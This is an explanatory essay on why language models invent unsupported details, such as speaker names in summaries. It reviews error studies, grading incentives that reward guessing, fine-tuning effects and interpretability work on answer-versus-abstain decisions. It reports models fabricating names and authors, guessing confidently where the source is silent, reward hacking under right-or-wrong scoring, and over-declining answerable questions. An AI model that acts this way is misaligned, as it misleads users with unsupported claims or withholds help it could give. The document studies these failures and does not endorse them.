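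Researchers asked GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a small open model, to summarise short everyday dialogues from two collections, SAMSum and DialogSum. Two linguists marked the parts of each summary that misrepresented the dialogue or had no evidence in it, and one of the researchers then sorted the errors by type. For comparison, the researchers used summaries by older systems such as BART, which other teams had trained specifically to summarise and had already checked for errors.

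About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an error, a smaller share than for any of the older systems. But circumstantial inferences made up around 38% of the two language models' errors, compared with 1% of BART's. Statements credited to the wrong source made up 58% of the language models' errors about who or what the summary was referring to, compared with 5% of BART's. Errors in the newer summaries were also harder to detect. The best automatic checker reached 70% balanced accuracy on these summaries, compared with 76% on those from the older systems.

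The two language models date from 2023, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The rates also cover summarisation errors in general, and every speaker in the dialogues had a name or a label such as "#Person1#".

In one dialogue, Greg calls Betsy "honey" and asks her to pick up Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son". This is probably right, but he could be Greg's son from an earlier relationship, or a nephew. In another dialogue, Cameron calls Peyton "honey", and the summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter. The word "honey" supported the idea of a couple in the first summary and a parent and child in the second.

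Ramprasad and colleagues don't regard all such inferences as faults. Speakers leave out what they both already know, so anyone summarising a casual conversation has to fill some gaps. The researchers see more harm in a medical summary that infers diabetes from talk about blood sugar. In the published version of the paper, they use a milder term, "contextual inference".

This defence is weaker for speaker names, because a name can be likely without being supported by the transcript. A useful test of support is whether the transcript would read differently if someone else had been speaking. A transcript containing "I'm Jane Goodall" passes this test, but the Gombe transcript would read the same with another speaker. Even if Goodall were the guest in 70% of recordings with a transcript like this one, a model that always named her would be wrong in the other 30%.

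Later work has found similar inferences in tasks other than summarisation. In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025), models read a dialogue and recorded what each participant believed. After someone answered only "yes", one model recorded a belief about a location that wasn't in the correct annotation. Such inferences were particularly common where people referred to places or where the transcript had flaws. Automatic transcripts of meetings and podcasts often have flaws, so models may make similar inferences when reading them.

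People add unsupported content when they summarise conversations, as they do with news. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) scored human-written reference summaries of four kinds of conversation for faithfulness to the source. The summaries scored from 77 to 85 out of 100 and did substantially worse overall than the best models. Summaries of media interviews scored lowest, possibly because their writers knew things about the guests that weren't in the transcript.

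### Default names

A model is unlikely to choose "Sarah" for the Gombe interview because a famous person fits the subject so well. If the recording were of two programmers discussing a bug, no famous name would fit, and a default name might be the main alternative to a generic label. The studies of default names used fiction and made-up biographies, where the model is supposed to invent a name, so they show which names a model tends to choose but not how often it would put one in a summary.

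In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked each model version 30 times for biographies of fictional experts. "Elena Vasquez" appeared in 66% of the replies from Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, and "Aris Thorne" appeared in 93% of those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The equivalent name for OpenAI's GPT models was "Elara Voss", which peaked at 23%. Defaults can fade in later versions. "Elena Vasquez" fell to 6% in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 10% in Claude Opus 4.7.

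The default name also depends on the character's role. In *ai names*, a blog post about repeatedly asking a model to name characters, the model called every software developer Marcus Chen.

Brzozowski and Chung also found that default names come in pairs, which matters for interviews because they have at least two people to name. They asked nine versions of Claude for fictional duos, such as research partners. "Elena Vasquez" and "Marcus Chen" appeared together in about 26 of the 270 replies. If each version chose the two names independently, they would appear together in about 13, so one name seems to make the other more likely. The evidence is weaker for Claude Sonnet 4 alone, where the pair appeared in 23% of replies, compared with 18% expected by chance.

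The names that models settle on are not simply the most common ones in their training data. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models. "Elias" appeared in 26.5% of them and was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of recent novels. The training data for one of the models, OLMo 3, is public, and only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used after pretraining contained "Elias" or any of ten other favourite words, such as "lighthouse". A small number of examples seems to have had a large effect, though Hamilton and Mimno don't know why.

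Banning particular names doesn't stop models from repeating names. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) generated 44,782 stories with 20 models and compared several ways to reduce repetition. When they banned a fixed list of overused names, the models overused other names instead. The share of names that appear in official name registers also fell by more than half.

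Their own method asks the model for several sets of names and favours those it has used less. This cut the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name from 7.3% to 0.4%. More varied names are good for fiction, but in a summary they would still be invented, and readers would find that harder to recognise than with another Elena Vasquez.

Searching for a default name online may not show that the model invented it, either. On Zenodo, a research repository run by CERN, Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 papers attributed to journals that don't exist. Elena Vasquez was listed as an author on 77 of them, more than any other name. A website about volcanoes also lists Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen as its expert team. A reader who searched for either name could easily conclude that the summary had named a real scientist.

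### How one wrong name spreads

Suppose a summary attributes 12 statements to speakers, and each attribution has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 12 are right is 0.95¹², or about 54%, so about 46% of such summaries would contain at least one error. The average would be 0.6 errors per summary.

Attributions in a real summary aren't independent, because the model generates each one based on the text it has already written. After "Maria interviews Jane Goodall", the next sentence is very likely to begin "Goodall recalls". If the attributions were completely dependent, the model would choose a name once, with a 5% chance of error, and repeat it all 12 times. Only 5% of summaries would then contain errors, but each of those would contain 12, so the average would still be 0.6 errors per summary.

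Summaries of an interview with one guest probably fit this second pattern better, while summaries of a meeting with many speakers probably fit the first. Repeating a wrong name may also make it more convincing, since nothing in the summary contradicts it.

The same thing can happen across a conversation with a chatbot. If the user follows the Gombe summary with a request for a thank-you note to the guest, the note will probably begin "Dear Dr Goodall". In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of carry-over by generating replies with GPT-5.2 in 150 real chatbot conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 104 of the 729 replies (14.3%) as harmed by the model's earlier replies. Of these, 27 repeated a false claim from an earlier reply, and most of the others ignored a new instruction or reused unsuitable code.

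For the three most common types of error, the researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated the flagged replies again. Every flagged case disappeared, which shows that conversation length wasn't the cause. But the test partly guaranteed this result, because a model can't repeat an earlier error that is no longer there.

One of their examples closely resembles an invented speaker name. A user asked about "Cash for Clunkers", an American scheme that paid people to trade in old cars, and mentioned a paper on it. GPT-5.2 couldn't open the paper, so it wrote a general account of the research. The user later linked to the paper, by Mian and Sufi, and asked for a summary. The model credited it to Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer, who wrote a different paper on a related subject. When the researchers removed the model's earlier replies, the model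 summarised the paper without naming any authors.

Huang and colleagues think the first reply had probably drawn on work by Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer, which made those three names more likely to appear later. The excerpt they print from that reply doesn't mention the three researchers, so the model may also have associated them with the subject directly, as it might associate Goodall with Gombe.

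## Why training favours a guess over a blank

A model summarising the Gombe interview can always call Speaker 2 "an unnamed guest" and be right. Training often makes that wording less likely, because many tests and raters give more credit for a name, and because example summaries often contain facts that their sources lack. Most of the evidence comes from question answering, where leaving out the answer loses more credit than leaving a name out of a summary, so only part of it applies to speaker names.

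The best-known explanation comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They argue that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable, and that later training fails to remove them because most tests reward guessing. They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, so a correct guess at a speaker's name wouldn't count as one.

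### Errors that start in pretraining

The first half of the argument compares writing true statements with judging whether a statement is true. Any language model can act as a judge, because it gives every statement a probability. Statements above some threshold count as valid, and the rest count as false. Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Half of the judge's test consists of true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half consists of false ones, drawn evenly. They then prove that

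writing errors ≥ 2 × judging errors − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total frequency in real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling those probabilities.

Suppose a model has to complete "The guest on the podcast was" with one of 100 names. Only one is right, and nothing in the model's training favours any of them, so each gets a probability of 1%. With 99 wrong names, the threshold is 1/99, or about 1.01%, so every name falls below it and counts as false. That is wrong for the true half of the test and right for the false half, so the judging error rate is 50%. The formula then gives a writing error rate of at least 2 × 50% − 1/99, or 98.99%. The actual rate is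 99%, since the model picks a wrong name 99 times in 100.

A model learns to leave names out only as often as its training text does. If 30% of similar texts left the guest unnamed, a model that matched them would write "an unnamed guest" 30% of the time, and its errors would fall to about 69%. But most people who write about a podcast know who the guest was. A model that copies how often they omit the name will omit it too rarely, because it has less information than they did.

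A second bound covers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. When many facts in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, and the share that appear once estimates how often the next question will be about a missing fact.

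The "at least 20%" is approximate because the full bound subtracts several corrections. The largest is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, this correction is about 12 percentage points, which lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate to about 8%. With 100 million, the guaranteed minimum is about 18%. The bound is also difficult to apply to a real model because, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, researchers can estimate the share of unseen facts and the mismatch in probabilities only indirectly.

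### How tests reward a guess

Later training could teach a model to leave a blank when it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". If a model is 40% confident that Speaker 2 is Jane Goodall, naming her scores 0.4 points on average and a blank scores 0. Naming her would still score higher on average if the model were only 1% confident.

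"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores answers from 1 to 10, but the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

Their remedy is to choose a confidence level t, tell the model what it is, and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model with confidence p then earns, on average,

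p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

A blank always scores 0, so a guess scores higher on average only if p is greater than t, the chosen level. The table shows the average score for naming Goodall.

| Confidence in "Goodall" | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −2.00 |
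| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

This scoring rule rewards a correct speaker name whether or not the source supports it. A model that is 95% confident the speaker is Goodall has a higher expected score if it gives the name than if it leaves a blank, even under the heaviest penalty, although a reader can't confirm the name from the transcript. A test meant to discourage invented names would have to mark unsupported names wrong even when they are correct.

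*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini left many questions blank and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

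They also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every question twice and left a blank if its two answers disagreed. Judging from the published scores, the safeguard cut Google's Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% to 9% of questions, but also cut its right answers from 71% to 61%. Anyone choosing between the two versions by accuracy, the share of right answers, would therefore reject the safeguard.

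When Kalai and colleagues told the models how grading would work, the safeguard improved every model's score. Without it, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by leaving every question blank. Telling them the penalty for a mistake didn't stop them from guessing too much. The experiments show that accuracy scores can discourage a useful change, but they don't show how much of any model's guessing comes from such scores.

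### How far the theory applies to speaker names

The name of a speaker in a private meeting normally isn't in the training data. The bound based on facts seen once describes an average over questions similar to the training text, so it doesn't give a figure for any particular meeting. Kalai and colleagues mention town meeting notes as a likely source of facts that appear only once, but a model summarising a meeting like those of the Californian councils is given the transcript and doesn't need to recall who spoke.

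The transcript matters more to the pretraining argument. No pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, but a supported speaker name differs from an unsupported one because something in the source points to it. If "valid" means "supported by the source", a model that reads carefully could make few errors when judging whether a name is valid, and the formula would then no longer imply that it must make many errors when writing. Inventing a speaker name is more like miscounting the letters in a word than getting a birthday wrong. Kalai and colleagues attribute such miscounts to a model poorly suited to the task.

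They give a similar explanation for invented references to books and articles. Most publications appear many times online, in CVs and other people's reference lists, so the bound based on facts seen only once in training would predict few errors. But models have often invented references.

The grading argument is weaker for summaries too. "I don't know" scores nothing in a quiz, but a summary that says "a participant asked about the budget" loses only one detail and is still correct. None of the ten benchmarks specifically tests summarising. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that writers can handle uncertainty by leaving out details, which their three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" don't capture.

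Their theory also doesn't separate the effect of not knowing from the effect of being rewarded for an answer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes this point and sets up an experiment to separate them by comparing obscure but real cases with unanswerable ones, so that the model's ability to recall the answer stays about the same while the honest reply changes. Anonymous speakers resemble the unanswerable cases. Not knowing who spoke explains why a guessed name is often wrong, but not why the summary contains a name.

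*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a rebuttal to OpenAI's account, argues that better incentives may make guesses rarer but can't give a model any sense of what is true. According to the paper, OpenAI's account assumes that a model can already represent facts and notice when one is missing. The objection has some force for speaker names, since rewarding blanks would help much less if the model couldn't detect that the transcript leaves a speaker unnamed. The next section examines the evidence on whether models can detect this.

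Other critics argue that no model can avoid hallucination entirely. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, prove that for any list of models, one can define a set of correct answers on which each model fails at least once. For each model in turn, they pick a question and define its correct answer as something other than what that model would output. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain.

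The two positions conflict less than they seem to. In their proof, Mohsin and colleagues count every output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, including an abstention. But in a summary of an anonymous recording, "an unnamed guest" is a correct answer, so the theorem is no reason to expect an invented name.

### Example summaries that add facts

A more direct cause is that developers have trained summarisers on examples that contain unsupported content. Maynez and colleagues measured this in a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, each paired with a one-sentence summary by a journalist. Annotators checked 500 of the pairs and found that 76.9% of the summaries contained something the article didn't support. Added facts appeared in 73.1%, and misrepresented ones in 7.4%.

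The journalists hadn't made mistakes on this scale. Each "summary" was really the sentence that introduced the article on the BBC's site, and they didn't need to repeat it in the rest of the article. News stories often give someone's full name and position at the start and only a surname later, which may explain additions like the first name and title in the Juncker summary.

The four systems in the study added facts in 63% to 72% of their summaries, nearly as often as the journalists, but most of their additions were wrong. They seem to have learned to add facts as the journalists did, but without the journalists' knowledge. These systems are now outdated, and they learned to summarise from this one collection. Current models learn from far more varied examples, most of which their developers don't publish, so outsiders can't tell how common the problem still is.

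Podcasts create the same mismatch, because researchers have often used a podcast's own description as the example summary. If the description names a speaker and the transcript doesn't, training on the pair teaches the model to supply a name.

Descriptions have other faults as training examples. *Towards Abstractive Grounded Summarization of Podcast Transcripts* (2022) found that some are teasers rather than summaries, and that some shows reuse one description for several episodes. In *TREC 2020 Podcasts Track Overview* (2021), a report on a podcast summarisation contest, assessors rated only 71 of 179 descriptions good or excellent.

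### Training on facts the model doesn't know

An example can teach guessing even if everything in it is true. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) showed this with Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. Before any further training, they measured how unfamiliar each trivia question was by how often the model got it wrong. Then they trained several versions of the model that differed only in the answers they learned.

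One version of the model learned the correct answer to every training question and later gave confident wrong answers to unfamiliar ones. A second version learned to reply "I don't know" to the unfamiliar training questions and correctly to the rest, and it then said "I don't know" more often as new questions became less familiar. A third version was trained on just as many "I don't know" replies, but its later use of them didn't depend on whether a question was familiar. Blanks in the training examples therefore need to appear where the model lacks the answer.

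A model trained on examples it can't understand can still learn which answers are common for hard questions, and fall back on them. In one multiple-choice experiment, the correct answers to the unfamiliar questions in a training set were split evenly between B and C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model moved towards choosing each half the time.

If this carries over to summaries, training examples that correctly name a guest whom the transcript doesn't identify would teach a model to fill the gap with a likely name, while examples that say "an unnamed guest" instead would teach it to leave the name out. Kang and colleagues tested trivia, multiple-choice questions, biographies and plot summaries, but not speaker naming, and newer models are much larger than the ones they tested.

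Training a model on new facts can also damage what it already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, trained Google's PaLM 2-S on factual questions and varied how many of the answers were new to it. The model learned new facts slowly. They did little harm if training stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model performed best on separate questions.

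Longer training on new facts was much worse. Gekhman and colleagues trained one model only on new facts and another only on facts it already knew reliably, then tested both on other facts they had reliably known before training. After 50 passes through the training data, accuracy had fallen from 95.6% to 55.8% in the first model, but only from 98.7% to 98.4% in the second. Across all the mixtures of new and known facts they tried, errors rose roughly in proportion to the number of new facts the model learned.

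Researchers had suspected that such training teaches models a general habit of answering without knowledge. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the damage in newer open models, with a loss of about 15 percentage points, but found a different main cause. When they taught a model made-up facts about things with realistic names, such as that a fictional city called Bergadena was in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Teaching models even a million made-up facts about things labelled with random codes caused almost no forgetting.

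A habit of answering should have done similar harm in both cases, so the result suggests interference between similar names. This is compatible with the findings of Kang and colleagues, because they studied questions the model could never answer, while Kaplan and colleagues studied ones it used to get right. Interference might lead a model to confuse two primatologists with similar names, but the experiments by Kang and colleagues are more relevant to why a model names an anonymous speaker at all.

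### Rewards for confident and complete answers

Instruction tuning also adjusts a model according to scores for its own answers, and small changes in scoring can change what the model does when it doesn't know the answer. Kang and colleagues tried two scoring schemes that both gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. The first also took away 3 points for "I don't know", while the second took away none.

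If the model is again 40% confident in "Goodall", naming her scores 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 3, or −1, on average. This is better than the −3 for a blank under the first scheme, but worse than the 0 for a blank under the second. Under the second scheme, a guess scores better than a blank only above 60% confidence. The trained models followed this pattern on unfamiliar questions, guessing at random more often under the first scheme and abstaining more often under the second.

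In practice the scores often come from people or from a reward model, a model trained to predict how good an answer is. Reward models can guess too. Kang and colleagues trained a reward model on data in which every unfamiliar answer was correct, and it learned to rate unfamiliar answers as correct even when they were wrong. A reward model trained mostly on correct speaker names might likewise rate "Jane Goodall" as correct even if nothing in the transcript supported it.

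Grading can also reward guesses in summaries, because readers like names. The first question on the assessors' checklist in the TREC podcast contest was whether the summary included the names of the main people involved or mentioned. A summary that said "an unnamed guest" would get a "no" even if the recording never named the guest, while one with an invented name could get a "yes" if the assessor missed the mistake.

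Spotify's researchers wanted names in summaries for similar reasons. *Spotify at TREC 2020* (2021) reports that podcast listeners, asked what they looked for in a summary, emphasised names and places. The researchers built one of their two summarisers to include as many names as possible by selecting parts of the transcript that contained them, which would favour spoken names over names from the model's memory. Rewarding a current model for including names would have no such safeguard unless the grader also checked the names against the source.

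*Epistemic Traps* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why a small preference for honest answers might not be enough to prevent invented ones. In its model, a learner with mistaken assumptions about its feedback reliably settles on the truth only if the reward model approves truthful answers more than half the time and made-up ones less than half the time. Suppose it approves "an unnamed guest" 70% of the time and "Jane Goodall" 60% of the time. A learner with correct assumptions would choose "an unnamed guest", but one with mistaken assumptions could keep inventing names. How well this describes real training is unclear.

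Evidence from real models is mixed. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning, according to 2023 results that Kalai and colleagues reproduce. In their 2025 survey, Mohsin and colleagues link right-or-wrong grading to overconfidence and to reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the scoring. But OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank declining to answer above answering wrongly, and GPT-5-mini's many abstentions suggest that training can encourage a model to abstain rather than guess. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether raters prefer an invented speaker name to a blank.

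### Requests that ask for a name

Sometimes a request lets a model leave a blank but specifies a format only for an answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, in the form DD-MM and only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Meeting software often has the model fill in a form with an "assignee" for each task or a "speaker" for each quotation. These fields mostly contain names in the completed forms in the training text, so the model is likely to write a name. The software may also enforce the format by blocking any token that doesn't fit. The probabilities of the remaining tokens then rise, although the model has no new evidence.

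The illustrative figures from the previous section show how large this effect could be. After "In this episode, Maria interviews", "Jane" had a probability of 40%, "Sarah" 2%, generic wording 50% and everything else 8%. If a form accepted only "Jane" or "Sarah", and nothing else changed, "Jane" would rise to 40/42, or 95%. If the form also accepted "not stated", and that took the generic wording's 50%, "not stated" would have 54% and "Jane" 43%. A real form would change the figures in other ways, because the model also reads the field labels.

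Ordinary requests can have the same effect. "Who is being interviewed?" and "Write a headline with the guest's name" both imply that the name is available. But in "Summarise what Jane Goodall says", the user has supplied the name, so the summary can use it without inventing anything.

A form that accepts a blank can still end up with a doubtful name, as the council-meeting count suggests.

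## What happens inside the model when it answers instead of abstaining

Researchers who look inside a language model as it begins to answer a question often find a signal that separates questions it can answer from ones it can't. The model still attempts many of the questions it can't answer, instead of abstaining. Almost all of this evidence comes from question answering with fairly small models. No published study seems to have looked inside a model while it named an anonymous speaker in a summary, so the findings apply to invented names only by analogy.

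### How researchers read and change a model's activity

A model holds a list of numbers for each token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each list has 2,304 numbers, and 26 layers add to these numbers in turn. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's list separately. The model uses the final list to score every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities.

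To find out what the lists contain, researchers record them for many questions, label each question as answerable or unanswerable, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. A probe usually finds a direction, a pattern of numbers that is stronger in one group than in the other. A sparse autoencoder, which doesn't need labels, is a separate network that breaks each list down into a few active features out of many thousands. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature and judge what it responds to.

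A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so researchers also change the lists of numbers inside the model while it runs. Steering adds more of a direction to these lists, and ablation removes a direction or a whole part of the model. If the reply changes, and random changes of the same size don't have the same effect, the direction probably influences the reply.

A common measure of such a signal is its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. A useless signal gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

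### Features that mark a name as familiar

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues searched for features that indicate whether a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then picked the features that best separated the two groups across all four categories.

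One feature was active almost only on known names, such as LeBron James, while another was active on unknown names, such as Wilson Brown, an invented player. The unknown-name feature also responded to the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and to "20 Angry Men", an altered film title.

Strengthening the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, when before it had declined only some. Removing the feature's direction from the model made it decline far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

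Steering added activity about twice the normal size of the whole list, so it shows what the feature can do at extreme strength. The removal experiment is better evidence that the model relies on the feature in ordinary use.

Some attention heads in later layers carry facts from a name to the point where the answer begins. Ferrando and colleagues also found that strengthening the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model had learned facts about the person. The features came from the pretrained model but affected refusals in the instruction-tuned version, so instruction tuning probably reused an existing familiarity signal.

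However, familiarity is a poor test of whether the transcript supports a speaker's name. These features respond to a name that is already in the text, and the Gombe transcript has no name for Speaker 2. Once a summary contains "Jane Goodall", a familiarity feature should mark the name as known, because models have learned a lot about her, but it would not detect that the transcript doesn't support the name.

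Another feature in the same study, found in an older Gemma model, may be more relevant. It was active just before the reply and predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it responded to statements that the cause of a fire was still under investigation, or that police hadn't disclosed someone's condition. A feature for undisclosed information could plausibly respond to an unnamed speaker too, but the researchers didn't test this.

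### A default towards declining

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's small model from October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they built a more readable approximation of the model out of 30 million features and traced how the features affect one another. The method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to publish, so their results show that the mechanism exists but not how often it operates.

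When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it couldn't find a record of such a sports figure. Without the chat format, it completed a sentence about his sport with "Pickleball". In the chat version, a group of "can't answer" features was active, and part of their input came from features that respond to any conversation between a human and an assistant. This suggests that the model tends to decline by default. Unfamiliar names add to that tendency.

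When the model was asked about Michael Jordan, features linked to familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball". The researchers tested this account by changing the features. Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin question made the model name seemingly random sports, including chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified".

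Contrary to expectation, strengthening the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most effects needed changes much larger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

In their most relevant example, they asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model said it couldn't name a paper with confidence.

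Karpathy's name weakly activated the known-answer features, which suppressed the model's default of declining to answer, even though it didn't have a correct answer. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined. So recognising a person can be enough to trigger an answer about them, whether or not the model has the relevant fact.

The Gombe interview could have a similar effect. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that familiar topics, like familiar people, can suppress the default towards declining, and Gombe is a familiar topic. But a request for a summary differs from a question about Karpathy, because the model can do nearly all of the task. It has presumably overcome any default towards declining before it writes the first word. It is unknown whether a single missing detail could reactivate that default.

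### The margin between answering and abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the choice itself. They made a list of 17 tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unknown", "Unclear" and the "I" of "I don't know". Every other token counts as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is then

margin = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token

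Suppose someone gives a model the Gombe transcript and asks for Speaker 2's first name. The scores below are made up, and all other words are too unlikely to matter.

| First word | Type | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jane" | Answer | 2.0 | 40% |
| "Unknown" | Abstention | 1.5 | 25% |
| "Unclear" | Abstention | 1.3 | 20% |
| "I" | Abstention | 1.0 | 15% |

The margin is 2.0 − 1.5 = +0.5, which counts as a preference for answering, even though the abstaining words together have 60% of the probability. The researchers had the software always pick the most likely word, so a positive margin meant the reply began with an answering word. The first word agreed with the full reply in 97.6% of cases.

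The study tested ten instruction-tuned models from five families, including Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Phi-4. The models have 3 to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. The questions came from three datasets, 1,000 from each. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811. Even so, the models favoured answering on an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, with individual models ranging from 11% to 41%.

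Averaging the published results for the ten models shows how much the rate depends on what is missing.

| Dataset | Why some questions have no answer | AUROC | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Nobody knows the answer | 0.79 | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The passage doesn't contain it | 0.79 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | A document needed to work it out is missing | 0.86 | 10% | 42% |

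The models rarely gave unsupported answers on MuSiQue, but they also declined 42% of the questions they could have answered. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several documents, which may make models more cautious in general.

### When the passage lacks the answer

SQuAD 2.0 is the closest of the three to an anonymous transcript. The model is given a text and a reasonable-sounding question that the text doesn't answer. The models also gave unsupported answers most often on this dataset. Rates ranged from 10% for the larger Qwen model to 60% for the smaller Gemma model, and a larger model wasn't always better. Ministral 14B answered 52% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 28% for Ministral 3B.

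Answering one of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions resembles misattribution more than invention. Crowdworkers wrote them to look answerable, so the passage often contains something that resembles an answer, much as the Gombe transcript contains "Maria". The name "Jane Goodall" would have to come from the model's memory. The published results don't show how many of the wrong answers came from the passage and how many from memory.

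Readers may not mind some of the errors in the 39%. In one example, the passage is about a Scottish election in which many of Labour's key figures lost their seats, and the question is "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?" Ministral 3B replied that Labour's key figures did not return. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues count this as a failure to abstain, but the reply corrects the question's false premise and mostly keeps to the passage. A summary that named Goodall would neither correct a false premise nor keep to its source.

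### Why the signal doesn't always stop an answer

The researchers then looked for the parts of each model that control the margin. They attached an adjustable gate to each of the most promising attention heads and MLPs. A gate scales a part's output by a number between 0 and 1. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing all the gates open or all of them closed. The parts that mattered were those whose gates ended up closed despite the push to open, or open despite the push to close.

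These parts made up 2% to 12% of each model, with a median of 5.2%. The researchers call them the Commit-Abstain Circuit and divide them into parts that promote answering and parts that promote abstention. In all ten models, parts that promote answering outnumbered those that promote abstention in the first 60% of layers.

On unanswerable questions, support for an answer also built up early, growing through about the first 80% of the layers whether or not the model went on to abstain. It then dropped sharply when the model abstained. When the model answered, support kept growing until about 90% of the way through the layers, then dropped too little to change the outcome. The researchers conclude that models often answer because the push towards abstention comes late and is too weak to overcome the earlier push towards an answer.

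The timing results support this account, but the division into answering and abstaining parts is less clear than it would appear from the names. The gates classify a part by whether it adds more to the margin on answerable or unanswerable questions, not by whether it favours answering or abstaining. In the paper's example, a part that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones counts as "abstention-promoting", although it favours answering in both cases.

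Removing the parts also gave mixed results. Without the abstaining parts, six of the ten models shifted towards answering, as expected, but four shifted towards abstaining. Removing the answering parts made the models answer more on average, not less. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues explain that these parts help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, which it does less well without them. That seems right, but it makes "answering parts" a misleading name.

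The circuit doesn't account for the whole decision. In the Scottish election example, the 20 circuit parts with the largest reported effects contributed −5.2 to the margin, pushing it strongly towards abstention. The margin still favoured answering, at +1.4, so everything else in the model must have contributed about +6.6.

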